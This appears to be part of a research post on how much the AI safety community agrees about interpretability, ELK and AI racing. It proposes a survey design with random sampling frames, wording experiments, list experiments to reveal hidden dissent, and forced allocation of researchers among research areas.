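Few people criticized interpretability before 2023 because supporting it was easy, and many joined the field because it produced clear, publishable results. There is now plenty of criticism, and it is better evidence of agreement than the earlier lack of it, because critics who concede a point they could easily have attacked probably believe it. Segerie and Nanda, for example, thought interpretability was too popular but still wanted some people to work on it.

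ELK has few critics mainly because few people work on it. Objecting properly requires learning about reporters, human simulators and a long series of counterexamples, and it is much easier to work on something else. The lack of criticism also reflects some agreement, since even Soares thought a solution would be an enormous advance.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

A better survey would start with a sampling frame, a fixed list of everyone who might be invited. The list could combine people who have recently published safety papers with the staff of companies, nonprofits, government institutes and campaign groups. The organizers would publish the rules for the list in advance, draw names at random from both the Constellation circle and each group missing from the Summit, and report how many people in each group replied.

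Sixty replies per group would be enough to detect large differences. If 80% of one group and 60% of another agreed with a statement, the gap would be about 2.4 times its standard error. If a group were too small to provide sixty replies, the organizers could invite everyone in it.

The survey's first question should be open-ended. *Big Picture AI Safety*, for example, asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. If nobody mentioned interpretability or ELK before the survey did, that would suggest few people are counting on them.

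Respondents would then answer separate questions about each research area:

- Should anyone work on it?
- How much would solving its main problems reduce the risk of catastrophe?
- How much progress would ten more people make in two years?
- If it succeeded, would advanced AI be safe without another breakthrough?

They would also say how much they had read about the area, and they could answer "don't know". If most of them gave that answer for ELK, it would lack critics because few researchers had read about it.

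For racing, the organizers would need to ask instead whether competition between AI companies raises the risk, whether a careful company raises or lowers it by competing, and whether that company should stop if its rivals continue. To measure the effect of wording, they could show a random half of respondents only the sentence "Racing toward AGI is bad" before these questions, and show the other half a definition of racing as well. If 90% of the first half agreed with the sentence but only 50% of the second half did, much of the agreement in the first half would be due to leaving "racing" undefined.

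Anonymous answers would make dissent less risky, but some employees might not trust a promise of anonymity. The organizers could give half of them four harmless statements and ask only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same four plus "My company should stop training more capable models even if its rivals continue." If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of employees would agree with the extra statement, although nobody could tell which ones. If far fewer agreed when the organizers asked directly, that would suggest people were hiding their views.

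This method needs a lot of people. With 200 employees in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is ten percentage points. Reducing it to five would take 1,600 employees in total, more than four times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at four leading companies. To reach that number, the organizers would have to include people who work on capabilities, whose answers would also be interesting.

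The survey should also force people to choose. Respondents could distribute 100 researchers among ten areas, starting from the current distribution, so that adding someone to ELK would mean taking someone from another area. Company employees could say how many months of their company's lead they would give up if other companies slowed down too, and how many if their company slowed down alone. People who call ELK important but move nobody to it might think it intractable, which their earlier answers would show. If they instead said that ten more people would make a lot of progress, they probably don't consider ELK as important as they claimed.
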